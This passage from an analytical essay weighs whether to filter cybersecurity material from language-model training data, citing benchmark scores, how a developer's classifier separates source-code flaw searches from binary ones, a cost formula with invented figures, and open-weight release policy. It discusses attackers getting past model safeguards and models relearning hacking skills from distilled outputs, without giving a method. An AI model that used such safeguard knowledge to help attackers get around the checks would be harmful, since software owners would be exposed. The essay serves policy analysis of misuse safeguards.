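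Cyber skill overlaps with ordinary programming because both require a model to read a large program, work out how it behaves and write code that makes it do something specific. This overlap made the cyber filter on Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data weak, but the filter apparently didn't greatly reduce the model's coding ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. The coding score of the version trained without the filter would show how much ability was lost.

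Defensive and offensive cyber skills are just as hard to separate. Claude Opus 5 became better at finding software flaws but remained far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic lets users ask the model to search source code for flaws, which defenders often need, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is more common in attacks. A classifier can apply that distinction to each request, but a filter on training data could hardly do so, because one article about an old flaw teaches both how to find flaws and how to exploit them. The gap between finding and exploiting may not last, since Opus 5.5 caught up with the stronger Mythos line on Anthropic's cyber tests within two months.

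No published experiment appears to have trained a language model from scratch without cybersecurity data and then tested whether it could attack software. Roland and colleagues came closest by withholding cybersecurity text from small models, but they measured how well the models predicted text. A proper test would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same reinforcement learning on general coding and then compare the exploits they write. If the filtered model remained far worse, the case for filtering pretraining data would be much stronger.

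Until then, the evidence for closed models favours leaving cyber material in the pretraining corpus and deciding about midtraining data and reinforcement learning tasks after pretraining. The developer can then test the base model and rely much less on a forecast.

An example with invented figures shows which cost matters most. Attacks on computers are common, and Bengio and colleagues report that malicious actors and state-associated groups already use AI tools in them, so the formula for *L* needs the number of attempts instead of the chance of one. Suppose there are 1,000 serious attempts in eight months and each successful attack does $20 million of damage. The model's unrestricted help adds 20 percentage points to an attacker's chance, attackers have a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards, and a filter prevents 15% of the added harm:

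*L* = 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 × $20 million × 0.15 = $60 million

If the filter costs $3 million to build and run, and 30 million programmers use the model, *K* exceeds *L* once each programmer loses more than about 24 cents a month. Programmers who pay for a coding model would probably lose more than that from even a slight decline in quality. For an open-weight model with no working safeguards, where retraining cuts the prevented share to 5%, *L* is $200 million and the limit is about 82 cents a month. These calculations leave out the help that defenders would lose, and including it would weaken the case for filtering.

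For open-weight flagships, removing security tasks from the later stages of training by default is still reasonable, because a released model cannot be recalled and Moonshot's coding scores suggest that the cuts would do little harm to coding ability. AISI warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models, quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The cuts should include training examples written by other models. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Claude Fable's best outputs, and a model trained this way could relearn hacking skills from examples that look like ordinary code.

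Moonshot defines its release limit relative to other models. When it announced K3.1 Pro, it said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", The Indian Express reports. Maier adds that Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. But an open model is more useful to attackers than a closed model with the same score, because the closed model runs behind classifiers and its developer can withdraw it. Moonshot's rule also allows it to release more dangerous models whenever a closed developer releases a stronger one.

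A comparison with other open models would be more informative. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scores 85.7% on the same test, which is higher than the filtered Kimi and 4.8 points lower than the unfiltered one. Attackers could use DeepSeek's model instead, so Moonshot's filtering denied them only those 4.8 points. To judge open-weight cyber filtering, we still need to know how many more attacks would succeed because of that difference. If the number is close to zero, removing the data prevents almost no harm, however certain the developer is that its model will cross the threshold.
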